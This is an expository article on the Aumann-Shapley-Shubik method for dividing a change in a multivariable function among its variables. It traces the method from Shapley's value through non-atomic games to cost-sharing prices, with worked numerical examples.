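# The Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method: sharing costs and attributing changes in a function of several variables

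## The problem of dividing a change among several variables

The Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method divides a change in a function's value among the variables that produced it. It applies when an analyst knows the function exactly and knows the values of all its variables before and after the change. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik worked out the ideas behind it between the 1950s and the 1970s, while studying how cooperating players might share their gains. Economists later used the same ideas to share joint costs. The compound name dates from 2011.

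*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), the paper that coined the method's name, begins with a firm that buys a good from a foreign supplier. The firm's spending in home currency is the amount bought times the price per unit in foreign currency times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department determines the amount, the procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. A manager who wants to set bonuses or assign blame needs to divide the 86 into three sums of money, one for each variable.

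Each of these numbers, called an attribution, is the part of the change assigned to one variable. For a function *f*, the start point *r* gives the values of all variables before the change, and the end point *s* gives their values after it. Completeness is the requirement that the attributions add up to the whole change, *f*(*s*) − *f*(*r*).

In a linear function, each extra unit of a variable always adds the same amount *b* to the total, so the variable gets *b* times its change. Spending is not linear, since the cost of an extra unit depends on the price and the exchange rate. The natural substitute for *b* is the partial derivative, the rate at which the function changes when one variable moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The partial derivative of spending with respect to the amount is price times exchange rate, which is 12 × 1.5 = 18 at the end point. The amount rose by 1, so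 it gets 18. The same calculation gives 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. The three figures sum to 130.5, about 50% more than the actual rise in spending.

Derivatives at the start point do no better. They give 1, 44 and 2, which sum to only 47.

Both errors come from how the derivatives handle joint effects. The three changes would have added a total of 47 if each had happened alone. The other 39 is a joint effect, which arises only because several variables changed together. Price and exchange rate jointly account for 22 of it, amount and price for 11, amount and exchange rate for 0.5, and all three together for the last 5.5. Start-point derivatives leave out the 39. End-point derivatives count every two-variable effect twice and the three-variable effect three times, which gives 47 + 2 × 33.5 + 3 × 5.5 = 130.5. Taking the derivatives at some other single point might fix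 one example, but Sun and Sundararajan point out that no systematic choice of point works in general.

This difficulty arises in practice for anybody who has to explain a figure. In *Explaining the "Why"*, a study of changes in business statistics at the Chinese company Ant Group, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) regard sharing the joint effect as the hard part of the task.

### Switching one variable at a time

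A simple way to make the shares add up to the total change is to replace the inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the use of this method in American banks, where it is called "walk analysis". A bank forecasts its credit losses, and some months later forecasts them again with a new loan portfolio, a new economic scenario and perhaps a revised model. To explain the difference, the analyst starts with the old inputs, changes one to its new value, reruns the forecast and attributes the resulting change to that input. The analyst then does the same with each remaining input, keeping the earlier ones at their new values. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate forecasts cancel and the steps add up to the whole change.

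Applied to the purchasing example, two opposite orders give the following.

| Order of switching | Spending along the way | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, exchange rate | 4, 5, 60, 90 | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Exchange rate, price, amount | 4, 6, 72, 90 | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |

Both rows satisfy completeness, but the exchange rate is assigned 30 in one and 2 in the other. Each variable is assigned every joint effect it shares with the variables that switched before it, so the first to switch is assigned none. All three changes belong to the same quarter, so there is no basis in the firm's accounts for choosing one order over another, but a manufacturing manager would have good reason to care which order the analyst picked.

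### The Shapley value

One response is to try every order and average the results. Shapley used this idea in 1953 to define the Shapley value for cooperative games. A cooperative game has a set *N* of *n* players and a number *v*(*S*) for every group *S* of players, called a coalition. This number is the amount the coalition can obtain by itself. The problem is how the players should divide *v*(*N*), the amount they all obtain together.

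Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, gives a small example in which the players share a cost instead of a gain. A mathematician based in Washington lectures in New York and Boston, and the hosts pay the fares. A trip to New York alone costs 120 dollars, a trip to Boston alone costs 180, and a trip to both costs 180. Suppose the hosts sign up one after the other and each pays whatever its signing adds to the bill. If New York signs first, it pays 120 and Boston pays 60. If Boston signs first, it pays 180 and New York pays nothing. If both orders are equally likely, New York's expected payment is 60 and Boston's is 120. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value this way, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

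The random sign-up is only a device for calculation. Shapley's case for the value rested on axioms, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists as four:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to *v*(*N*).
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same.
- Additivity: the payoffs in the sum of two games are the sums of the payoffs in each.
- Dummy player: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

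Shapley's theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies all four. (His original list had three axioms, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because a single condition did the work of both efficiency and the dummy axiom.)

The lecture tour shows how the axioms pin down the answer without any mention of orders. Split the fares into three simpler bills: a charge of 120 whenever New York takes part, a charge of 180 whenever Boston takes part, and a rebate of 120 whenever both do. Boston is a dummy in the first bill, so New York pays all of it. New York is a dummy in the second, so Boston pays all of that. The two hosts are interchangeable in the rebate, so symmetry gives each of them 60. Additivity then puts the pieces together: New York owes 120 − 60 = 60 and Boston owes 180 − 60 = 120. A similar decomposition works for any number of players, and it leads to the general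 formula

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the amount player *i* adds by joining the coalition *S*. The fraction before it is the proportion of the *n*! possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

The result relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a requirement of fairness. Serrano treats it as little more than a mathematical convenience. He also reports a 1985 theorem of Young's that replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with the condition that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

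When the Shapley value is applied to a change in a function, the variables are the players. A variable joins the coalition by switching from its old value to its new one, and *v*(*S*) is the change in *f* when only the variables in *S* have switched. A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the variables can switch. In the purchasing example there are six orders, and the average contributions are about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate.

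To compute the average for *k* variables, the analyst must know the function's value at all 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of old and new values. A bank that already has its old and new forecasts needs six further runs for three inputs but 1,022 for ten. Each combination must also make sense, and Mei and Lin warn that some do not. For example, a new version of a model may be unable to read the old data. They recommend treating such inputs as a single player.

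### Moving along a path

In a walk, each variable jumps from its old value to its new one while the others wait. The variables could also move gradually and all at once. A path from *r* to *s* is a rule that gives the position of every variable at each moment *t*, from *t* = 0, when all are at their old values, to *t* = 1, when all have reached their new ones. Write γ(*t*) for the position at time *t* and γ<sub>*i*</sub>′(*t*) for the speed of variable *i*. A path method credits variable *i* with

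$$z_i(r,s)=\int_0^1 \partial_i f(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

The formula repeats the earlier calculation with derivatives, but over many tiny steps instead of one large one. At each step, it multiplies the partial derivative with respect to variable *i* at the current point by the small change in that variable, then adds the result to the variable's share.

This restores completeness because the joint effects are negligible over a very short step, so the variables' separate contributions add up to the change in *f* over that step. Summed over all the steps, the contributions equal *f*(*s*) − *f*(*r*). This is the gradient theorem, which holds for every path, provided *f* is smooth enough to have the derivatives in question. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026), which uses path attributions to explain why one item scores above another, notes that the choice of path generally changes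 how the total is divided among the variables, though not the total itself.

Suppose the function is the product *xy*, and *x* and *y* both go from 0 to 1. The change is 1, all of it a joint effect, and its division between *x* and *y* depends on the path they take. Along the straight line, *x* and *y* are always equal, and each receives ½. If *x* moves first, it changes while *y* is still zero, so *x* receives nothing and *y* receives the entire 1. Along the curve *y* = *x*², *x* receives ⅓ and *y* receives ⅔.

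The middle case is a walk of the kind that banks use. Switching variables one at a time traces a path along the edges of a box with *r* and *s* at opposite corners, so walks are path methods too. Sun and Sundararajan also count any fixed weighted average of such paths as a path method, which includes the average over all orders. They require each variable to move only towards its new value. Otherwise, a variable that starts and ends at the same value could change along the way and receive credit. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) identifies several methods currently used to explain neural networks in which the paths allow this.

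The same paper relates the path's influence to the function's mixed partial derivatives, which measure how the effect of one variable changes as another variable changes. If these derivatives are zero everywhere, there are no joint effects to divide, so every path gives the same attributions.

### Cost sharing as a change from zero

Economists used path methods to divide costs before anyone used them to explain changes. A reservoir may serve irrigation, flood control and electricity generation, and a telephone network carries many kinds of call. The cost depends on all the demands together, and somebody has to decide what each user pays. According to Young, the payments in all such problems must cover the cost exactly, and there is no objective basis for tracing the cost to particular users.

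Formally, cost sharing is the attribution problem with a start point of zero. The variables are the quantities demanded, and the function is the cost of meeting them. The change is from zero demand and zero cost to the actual demand and its cost. The attributions are the cost shares, and completeness is what economists call budget balance.

Marginal-cost pricing fails in the same way as end-point derivatives. Economists favour a price equal to the cost of one more unit because it correctly signals to buyers what their consumption costs. Young notes that such prices cover the total cost only in very special cases. Suppose that the cost is the square root of total demand and that two users want 2 units each, so the total cost is 2. One more unit costs about ¼, and charging that price for all four units brings in 1, half of the total cost.

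The general problem differs from cost sharing in two ways. First, cost normally rises with demand, so a negative share would be strange, but a negative attribution is sensible for a variable that lowered the total. Second, the start point matters in its own right. Subtracting the cost shares at *r* from those at *s* gives attributions that add up to the change, but they correspond to a path from *r* down to zero and back up to *s*. Take *xy* again, with *x* fixed at 1 while *y* rises from 1 to 2. An equal split of each product gives *x* a share of ½ before and 1 afterwards, so subtraction attributes ½ to *x* even though *x* did not change.

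### Two classes of functions and a compound name

How much the choice of path matters depends on the form of the function. An additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n).$$

When a function is a sum of terms that each depend on a single variable, the variables do not interact, so each receives the change in its own term, even if the terms are nonlinear. Sun and Sundararajan show that additivity, the dummy axiom and completeness together allow no other division.

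A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no variable appears above the first power:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{I} c_I\prod_{i\in I}x_i ,$$

where *I* runs over the sets of variables and each *c*<sub>*I*</sub> is a constant. If all variables but one stay fixed, the function is a straight line in the one that moves, though the slope of that line may depend on the others. The firm's spending is multilinear, with a single product of three variables. The function *x*²*y* is neither multilinear nor additively separable, and it is not a sum of two such functions either.

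The name "Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method" refers to two rules that agree on one class of functions. The Aumann-Shapley method is the path method that follows the straight line from *r* to *s*. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the variables one at a time and averages over all orders. The two methods give the same attributions for every start and end point exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one.

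## From Shapley's value to games with a continuum of players, 1953–1974

Shubik published the first of the two rules in 1962, nine years after Shapley defined the value. Aumann and Shapley published the second in 1974. Both rules apply Shapley's average over random orders, but to different kinds of players. Shubik's players were whole departments of a firm, while Aumann and Shapley studied games with infinitely many players, each too small to affect the total.

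### Departments as players

Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, traced his interest in the subject to consulting work with Harlan Mills for a chemical company. The problem was how to allocate overheads, the costs that a firm bears for all its departments together. Accountants had several acceptable ways of dividing these costs among departments, and the managers of independent profit centres acted on the resulting figures. A department that earns more than it costs can show a loss once accountants charge it for part of the head office's costs. If the firm then closes the department, the head office still costs as much as before.

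Shubik wanted an allocation that would help with such decisions, including major investments, pricing, and closing, merging or splitting departments. He knew that many economists saw no point in allocating joint costs, but he replied that their criticism was not valid unless they had a better and workable alternative for the purpose.

He proposed writing down the properties of a good accounting system as axioms, and he thought that Shapley's axioms could serve if read as accounting conventions. Efficiency means that the books balance. The dummy axiom means that a department pays nothing if it adds nothing to the cost of any group. Additivity, as Young explains, means that an accountant can allocate maintenance, marketing and interest separately and add up the results, and a department's total charge will not depend on how the firm sorts its costs into headings.

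In the resulting game the departments are the players, and *c*(*S*) is what the departments in *S* would spend if they operated without the others. Shapley's formula gives each department's charge. Shubik called the value "the combinatoric version of marginal analysis". Ordinary marginal analysis takes the cost of one more unit at a single level of output, while the value averages the cost a department adds across all the groups it might join.

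Young argues for the Shapley value on the basis of incentives. If a manager lowers what a department adds to the cost of every group, the Shapley value never raises that department's charge. Some established methods can raise it. Young applies one of them, the "separable costs remaining benefits" method for reservoirs, to figures based on the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams. An overrun of 3,000 on a total cost of 515,000 raises the charges for navigation and flood control but lowers the charge for electricity by 169. Under the Shapley value, the charge for each of the three purposes would rise by 1,000.

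The value can also give results that many accountants would find odd. Shubik's example comes from a lawsuit about a brokerage firm whose communication network served both its stock accounts and its money market fund. He imagines a network that costs 100 regardless of use and has three customers, one of whom uses it twice as much as either of the others. Under the value, each customer's share is 33⅓, because any group of customers needs the whole network. The first to join therefore adds 100 to the cost and the rest add nothing, and each is equally likely to be first. Usage does not affect the shares because the game records only which customers take part. Shubik noted that the real case, with large numbers of traders in every class, would have called for a game with a continuum of players.

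### The Shapley-Shubik formula

When a known function gives the cost of meeting *n* demands, the cost of serving a group *S* alone is the value of that function with all demands outside *S* set to zero. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, accordingly describes the Shapley-Shubik method as the Shapley formula applied to stand-alone costs. For a change from *r* to *s*, the variables outside *S* stay at their old values instead of zero. Write *f*(*s*<sub>*S*</sub>, *r*<sub>−*S*</sub>) for the value of *f* when the variables in *S* have their new values and all the others have their old ones. Variable *i* then receives

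$$z_i^{SS}(r,s)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(s_{S\cup\{i\}},r_{-(S\cup\{i\})})-f(s_S,r_{-S})\bigr].$$

With two variables there are only two orders, and the formula for the first variable reduces to

$$z_1^{SS}=\tfrac12\bigl[f(s_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(s_1,s_2)-f(r_1,s_2)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing variable 1 while variable 2 has its old value, and the second is the effect of the same change when variable 2 has its new value.

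### What happens when a department splits

Shubik pointed out that a firm's general management decides how many players there are. This gives management more influence over the charges than it may realise, because splitting one player into two can change the Shapley value even if demand and cost remain the same.

If the cost is again the square root of total demand, and departments A and B each want 2 units, the total cost is 2 and by symmetry each pays 1. If management then divides B into two departments that want 1 unit each, A is equally likely to come first, second or third. It adds √2 ≈ 1.41 to the cost if it comes first, √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 if it comes second and 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 if it comes last. Its charge is the average of these, about 0.91, which is about 9% less than before, although its own demand has not changed. The two halves of B together pay 1.09.

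If management also split A, making each of the four units a player, each unit would pay ½ by symmetry and A would again pay 1. Splitting everything as finely as possible is therefore one way to make the charges independent of the organisation chart. Doing so requires a theory of games with very many very small players.

### Games in which no single player matters

Aumann and Shapley developed such a theory in a series of RAND Corporation memoranda and published it as the book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* in 1974. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, describe a non-atomic game as an infinite-person game in which no individual player has any special significance. Economists had begun to use such games to model mass phenomena. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives the example of a corporation in which a few major stockholders vote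 alongside an "ocean" of minor ones. The major stockholders are atoms, players who have weight on their own, and a non-atomic game consists only of the ocean.

The set of players *I* is a continuum, such as the interval from 0 to 1. Coalitions are its measurable subsets, meaning those that can be assigned a size. A game is a function *v* that gives each coalition a worth, with *v*(∅) = 0. A measure μ gives each coalition's size. It is non-atomic, which means that any coalition of positive size contains a smaller one that also has positive size. Length is the standard example, since a single point has length zero.

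In the games of interest here a single player receives zero as well, so a list of individual payoffs would carry no information. A value φ therefore assigns a payoff φ*v*(*S*) to every coalition *S*, and the payoff of a union of coalitions with no members in common is the sum of their payoffs. Aumann and Shapley required four properties of a value. Efficiency is the same as in Shapley's list. Symmetry now means that if the players exchange roles, their payoffs move with the roles. Linearity extends additivity by requiring that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its value by that constant. Positivity, which is new, means that if enlarging a coalition never lowers its worth, no coalition receives a negative payoff.

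The four axioms do not include Shapley's dummy axiom, which Neyman counts among the further properties that the value has in the cases of interest. The main use of positivity is technical. Aumann and Shapley had to treat most games as limits of simpler ones, and on the spaces they studied, positivity ensures that games close to each other have values close to each other.

No rule satisfies the four axioms on the space of all games with a continuum of players, so the theory is restricted to smaller classes of games. The central class, pNA, consists of weighted sums of powers of non-atomic measures of total size 1, and the limits of such sums. These limits are defined using a distance that adds up all the rises and falls in the difference between two games as a coalition grows. Every continuously differentiable function of finitely many non-atomic measures belongs to pNA if it is zero for the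 empty coalition. Aumann and Shapley proved that exactly one value exists on pNA.

The uniqueness proof starts with a game whose worth depends only on the size of the coalition, *v*(*S*) = *f*(μ(*S*)), where the whole set has size 1. Rearranging the players in any way that preserves sizes leaves this game unchanged, so by symmetry it must leave the payoffs unchanged too. The only additive payoffs with this property are multiples of μ itself, and efficiency fixes the multiple:

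$$\varphi(f\circ\mu)=f(1)\,\mu .$$

Every coalition thus receives a share of the total proportional to its size. For example, μ, μ² and μ³ all have the value μ. Linearity extends the result to weighted sums of powers, and continuity, which follows from positivity, extends it to the limits of those sums.

The same formula covers voting. Voting games lie outside pNA because the worth of a coalition jumps from 0 to 1 when it reaches the quota, but Aumann and Shapley also proved that the value exists and is unique on a larger class that includes them. If no single voter has any weight, each bloc's value is its fraction of the votes, for any quota strictly between none and all of the votes.

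### Why only the straight line counts

Division by size is enough when there is one kind of player, but a function of several variables needs several kinds. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, illustrate this with several types of corn in one heap, an idea they credit to the researchers who used it to set telephone rates at Cornell University. The heap is the continuum of players, and the worth of any part of it is the cost of producing that part. The combined value of the players of one type is that type's share of the total cost.

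To find it, suppose first that the heap consists of a large but finite number of small portions. Each portion arrives at a time drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. When a portion arrives at time *t*, each other portion has already arrived with probability *t*.

If a type is cut into *m* equal portions, the fraction of it that has arrived by time *t* has mean *t* and standard deviation √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*). At *t* = 1/2, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for 100 portions and half a percentage point for 10,000. When the portions are very small, about the same fraction *t* of every type is therefore present. The quantities on hand stay close to *ta*, where *a* is the vector of total quantities, and *ta* moves along the straight line from zero to *a* as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Orders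 in which all of one type arrives before any of another are possible, but their combined probability is negligible.

A small portion of type *i* adds approximately its own size times the partial derivative of the cost at *ta*. All arrival times are equally likely, so its average contribution is its size times the average of that derivative along the line. Adding up the portions of type *i* gives the share

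$$a_i\int_0^1 \partial_i f(ta)\,dt .$$

This is the diagonal formula. The name comes from measuring each quantity as a fraction of its total, which turns the straight line into the diagonal of a cube. For a start point other than zero, the portions are small parts of the change in each variable, and the formula becomes the Aumann-Shapley method:

$$z_i^{AS}(r,s)=(s_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(r+t(s-r)\bigr)\,dt .$$

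Neyman states the limit precisely for continuously differentiable *f*. For any chosen fraction, a player's Shapley value in the finite game differs from the diagonal formula by at most that fraction of the player's size, as long as all the players are small enough. The portions need not be equal, either within a type or across types.

The economist Jean-François Mertens, in *Values and Derivatives* (1980), describes a tiny player's value as its marginal contribution to a "perfect sample" of the population, averaged over all sample sizes. A perfect sample contains the same fraction of every type of player. Samet and colleagues offer a more practical reading, in which a factory starts from nothing and produces all the goods together in fixed proportions. As production grows, an accountant charges each new unit of a good that good's current marginal cost. When production ends, each good's average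 charge per unit is its Aumann-Shapley price.

Aumann and Shapley also compared the value with the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could obtain alone. The fourth memorandum, *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part IV* (1970), considers games in pNA in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining and worth grows in proportion to scale. In these games, the value is the only division in the core. Proportional growth keeps the partial derivatives constant along the line, so their average equals the derivatives at the end point. This is one of the special cases in which marginal-cost prices exactly cover the total cost.

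### The two rules applied to *x*²*y*

The function *x*²*y* shows how far the two rules can differ. When both variables go from 0 to 1, so does the function, but it stays at zero until both have moved. The Shapley-Shubik method therefore assigns the whole increase of 1 to whichever variable switches second, and each variable receives ½ on average.

The Aumann-Shapley method uses the partial derivatives 2*xy* and *x*², which along the line *x* = *y* = *t* are 2*t*² and *t*². The attributions are

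$$z_x=\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt=\tfrac23,\qquad z_y=\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13 .$$

The axioms yield the same numbers without any mention of orders or paths. Let μ(*S*) and ν(*S*) be the fractions of *x*'s change and *y*'s change that a coalition *S* contains, so that the game is μ²ν. For any positive numbers *a* and *b*, the mixture (*a*μ + *b*ν)/(*a* + *b*) is a measure of total size 1, so its cube has the mixture itself as its value. Multiplying by (*a* + *b*)³ gives

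$$\varphi\bigl((a\mu+b\nu)^3\bigr)=(a+b)^2(a\mu+b\nu).$$

Because φ is linear, both sides are polynomials in *a* and *b*, and their coefficients must match. The coefficient of *a*²*b* is 3φ(μ²ν) on the left and 2μ + ν on the right. So φ(μ²ν) = ⅔μ + ⅓ν, which assigns ⅔ to *x* and ⅓ to *y*.

Cutting the variables into finer and finer steps leads from the equal split to this one. Divide each variable's change into *m* steps of size 1/*m* and treat all 2*m* steps as players. Suppose that *k* other steps of *x* and *j* steps of *y* have already arrived when a particular step of *x* arrives. That step raises *x* from *k*/*m* to (*k* + 1)/*m* while *y* is at *j*/*m*, so it adds

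$$\frac{(k+1)^2-k^2}{m^2}\cdot\frac{j}{m}=\frac{(2k+1)\,j}{m^3}.$$

If the step arrives at time *u*, each other step is already present with probability *u*. There are *m* − 1 other steps of *x* and *m* steps of *y*, so the mean of *k* is (*m* − 1)*u* and the mean of *j* is *mu*. The two numbers are independent once *u* is fixed, so the expected contribution at time *u* is

$$\frac{\bigl(2(m-1)u+1\bigr)\,mu}{m^3}=\frac{2(m-1)u^2+u}{m^2}.$$

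The averages of *u*² and *u* between 0 and 1 are ⅓ and ½. One step of *x* therefore receives (4*m* − 1)/(6*m*²), and all *m* of them together receive

$$\frac{4m-1}{6m}=\frac23-\frac1{6m}.$$

| Steps per variable | Attribution to *x* | Attribution to *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 |

With one step per variable, this is the Shapley-Shubik method, and as the number of steps grows it approaches the Aumann-Shapley method. Sun and Sundararajan describe this limit geometrically, using random walks on an increasingly fine grid. On the coarsest grid the walk follows the edges of the box, and on very fine grids nearly all walks stay close to the diagonal.

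The term 1/(6*m*) arises because some joint effects involve only two players instead of three. The product *x*·*x*·*y* is a sum of *m*³ equal pieces, one for each choice of a step from the first *x*, a step from the second *x* and a step from *y*. In a fraction 1 − 1/*m* of the pieces, the two steps of *x* are different, so three players share the piece equally and *x* receives ⅔ of it. In the remaining pieces, both factors of *x* use the same step, so two players share the piece and *x* receives ½. The weighted average is ⅔(1 − 1/*m*) + ½(1/*m*), which equals the formula above.

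In the limit, each of the two factors of *x* gets the same share as *y*, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method counts *x* once. More generally, when the variables start from zero, the Aumann-Shapley method divides a product such as *x*<sup>*p*</sup>*y*<sup>*q*</sup> in proportion to the exponents *p* and *q*. If every exponent is 1, the shares are equal, as they are under the Shapley-Shubik method. The exact condition under which the two methods agree builds on this fact.

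Dividing *y* more finely has no effect on the shares, because the function is linear in *y* and steps of *y* therefore have no joint effects with each other. Dividing *x* alone raises its share from ½ towards ⅔. If *x* and *y* were the activities of two departments and *x*²*y* were a cost, the first department would pay more simply because management had split it into many small offices.

### What each rule leaves out

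The Shapley-Shubik method uses only the function's values at the corners of the box, where each variable has either its old or its new value, while the Aumann-Shapley method uses only the derivatives along the diagonal. Neyman calls this the diagonal property and reports that every continuous value has it, meaning that two games have the same value if they agree on all coalitions that are almost perfect samples of the players.

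Adding the term *x*(*x* − *y*)² to *x*²*y* leaves the Aumann-Shapley attributions at ⅔ and ⅓, because the term and its first derivatives are zero wherever *x* = *y*. But at the corners, the function now equals 1 when only *x* has switched from 0 to 1, 0 when only *y* has, and 1 when both have. Switching *x* adds 1 whether it happens first or second, so the Shapley-Shubik method attributes the whole change to *x*. If the function is a cost and the user of *x* could have operated alone, the stand-alone cost of 1 is relevant, but the Aumann-Shapley method gives it no weight. If the quantities grew together, a situation with all of *x* and none of *y* never arose, and it is hard to see why its cost should affect what either user pays.

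The formula uses only derivatives along a single line, so it can fail when the function has a kink there. Samet and colleagues give the example of max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), with both quantities rising from 0 to 1. The cost depends only on *x*<sub>1</sub> on one side of the diagonal and only on *x*<sub>2</sub> on the other. On the diagonal, the partial derivatives do not exist, so the formula cannot be applied.

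With three variables, the shares may still depend on how the players are divided into steps, even as the steps become finer. Neyman cites an example from the 1974 book in which the worth of a coalition is the smallest of three measures. An example is a product that needs one unit of each of three components, so that the scarcest component limits the output. Near the diagonal the three are almost equally plentiful, and random fluctuations determine which is scarcest. If the steps are equally fine for all three, each component is scarcest a third of the time and receives ⅓. If the steps of one component are much coarser, its quantity fluctuates much more than the others, so it is scarcest about half the time and receives about ½, leaving about ¼ for each of the others. Making all the steps finer in the same proportion does not remove the difference.

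For smooth functions, such fluctuations have no effect in the limit, because the derivatives barely change over short distances. The symmetry axiom would require equal shares for the three components. Mertens later constructed a value that covers this game by averaging over small random displacements from the diagonal. It gives each component ⅓, even though some sequences of finer and finer steps lead to other shares.

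## Telephone bills, transport costs and the axioms for prices, 1978–2001

Cornell University was the first to use the diagonal formula to set real prices. It bought telephone services in bulk and had to recover the cost from many small users. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) wanted fair rates that covered the whole bill. They described the problem as a non-atomic game and used its value to set the rates. Samet and Tauman (1982) report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* that Cornell adopted the scheme for its internal billing.

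The players in this game are the calls, and calls that have the same effect on cost form one type. The rate for each type is its share of the bill divided by the amount of calling of that type.

The users could instead have been the players, as departments were for Shubik. In a chapter of the volume Young edited, Mirman, Tauman and Zang argue against this choice when the aim is to find what each good contributes to cost. Cost depends only on the total quantity of each good, so they think prices should too. If the users are the players, two departments can change the prices by passing calls to each other, even though the university makes the same calls as before.

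### Five axioms for prices

The justification for Cornell's rates still relied on game theory. In 1982, two pairs of authors independently replaced the game theory with axioms about costs and quantities. In *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath (1982) proved that exactly one procedure has four properties they considered desirable. Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman derived the same procedure from five axioms.

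A price rule starts from a cost function *f* with *f*(0) = 0 and a list *a* of the quantities produced. It gives a price *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*, *a*) for one unit of each good *i*. The five axioms are:

- Cost sharing: revenue equals cost, so *a*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>(*f*, *a*) + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*p*<sub>*n*</sub>(*f*, *a*) = *f*(*a*).
- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of two parts, such as labour and materials, each price is the sum of the prices for the parts, so *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f* + *g*, *a*) = *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*, *a*) + *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*, *a*).
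- Positivity: if producing more never lowers the cost at any output up to *a*, no price is negative, so *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*, *a*) ≥ 0.
- Consistency: goods that are the same to the producer have the same price. If the cost depends only on the total, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>), then *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*, *a*) = *p*(*g*, *a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>).
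- Rescaling: a change of unit changes the price in proportion. If *g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *f*(λ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>), then *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*, *a*) = λ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*, (λ<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

Samet and Tauman illustrate the consistency axiom with red and blue cars, which cost the same to make and so should have the same price. They illustrate the rescaling axiom with a price per tonne, which should be 1,000 times the price per kilogram.

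The uniqueness theorem covers all continuously differentiable cost functions with *f*(0) = 0. On this class, exactly one price rule satisfies the five axioms:

$$p_i(f,a)=\int_0^1 \partial_i f(ta)\,dt .$$

This is the share given by the diagonal formula, divided by the quantity *a*<sub>*i*</sub>.

With a single good, the cost-sharing axiom alone determines the price, which must be the average cost *f*(*a*)/*a*. Mirman, Tauman and Zang present the other axioms as familiar properties of average cost that should still hold when a firm makes several goods together. No product then has an obvious average cost of its own, and they regard the Aumann-Shapley price as the natural extension of average cost.

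Their chapter also shows how the Shapley-Shubik method violates consistency. A factory makes 40 units of product A and 200 of product B at a total cost of 1,000 dollars, using a cheap machine that lacks the capacity for both. The Shapley-Shubik method charges 5.50 dollars for a unit of A and 3.90 for a unit of B. If the accountants record B as two products, 10 units of C and 190 of D, the method charges 9.00 for a unit of C and 3.79 for a unit of D, although C and D are identical, and the price of A falls to 4.75. The Aumann-Shapley prices, 1.82 for A and 4.64 for B, do not change when B is recorded as two products.

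The list contains no dummy axiom, but Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, shows that consistency and rescaling imply one. His version of consistency also applies when only some of the goods merge or when they exchange labels. Suppose the cost does not depend on good *j*, whose price is *p*. If each unit of *j* is divided into a third and two thirds, and the two pieces are sold as separate goods, consistency and rescaling give them the prices *p*/3 and 2*p*/3. But neither piece affects the cost, so they play the same role in the cost function and must have the same price, which requires *p* = 0.

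Additivity was the hardest of Shapley's axioms to defend, and it is needed here too. Samet and Tauman derive it from two conditions that are more concrete. Aggregation means that a bundle of one unit each of several goods costs the sum of their prices. Separability means that if a firm makes cars and shoes independently, the price of cars depends only on the cost of making cars, and likewise for shoes.

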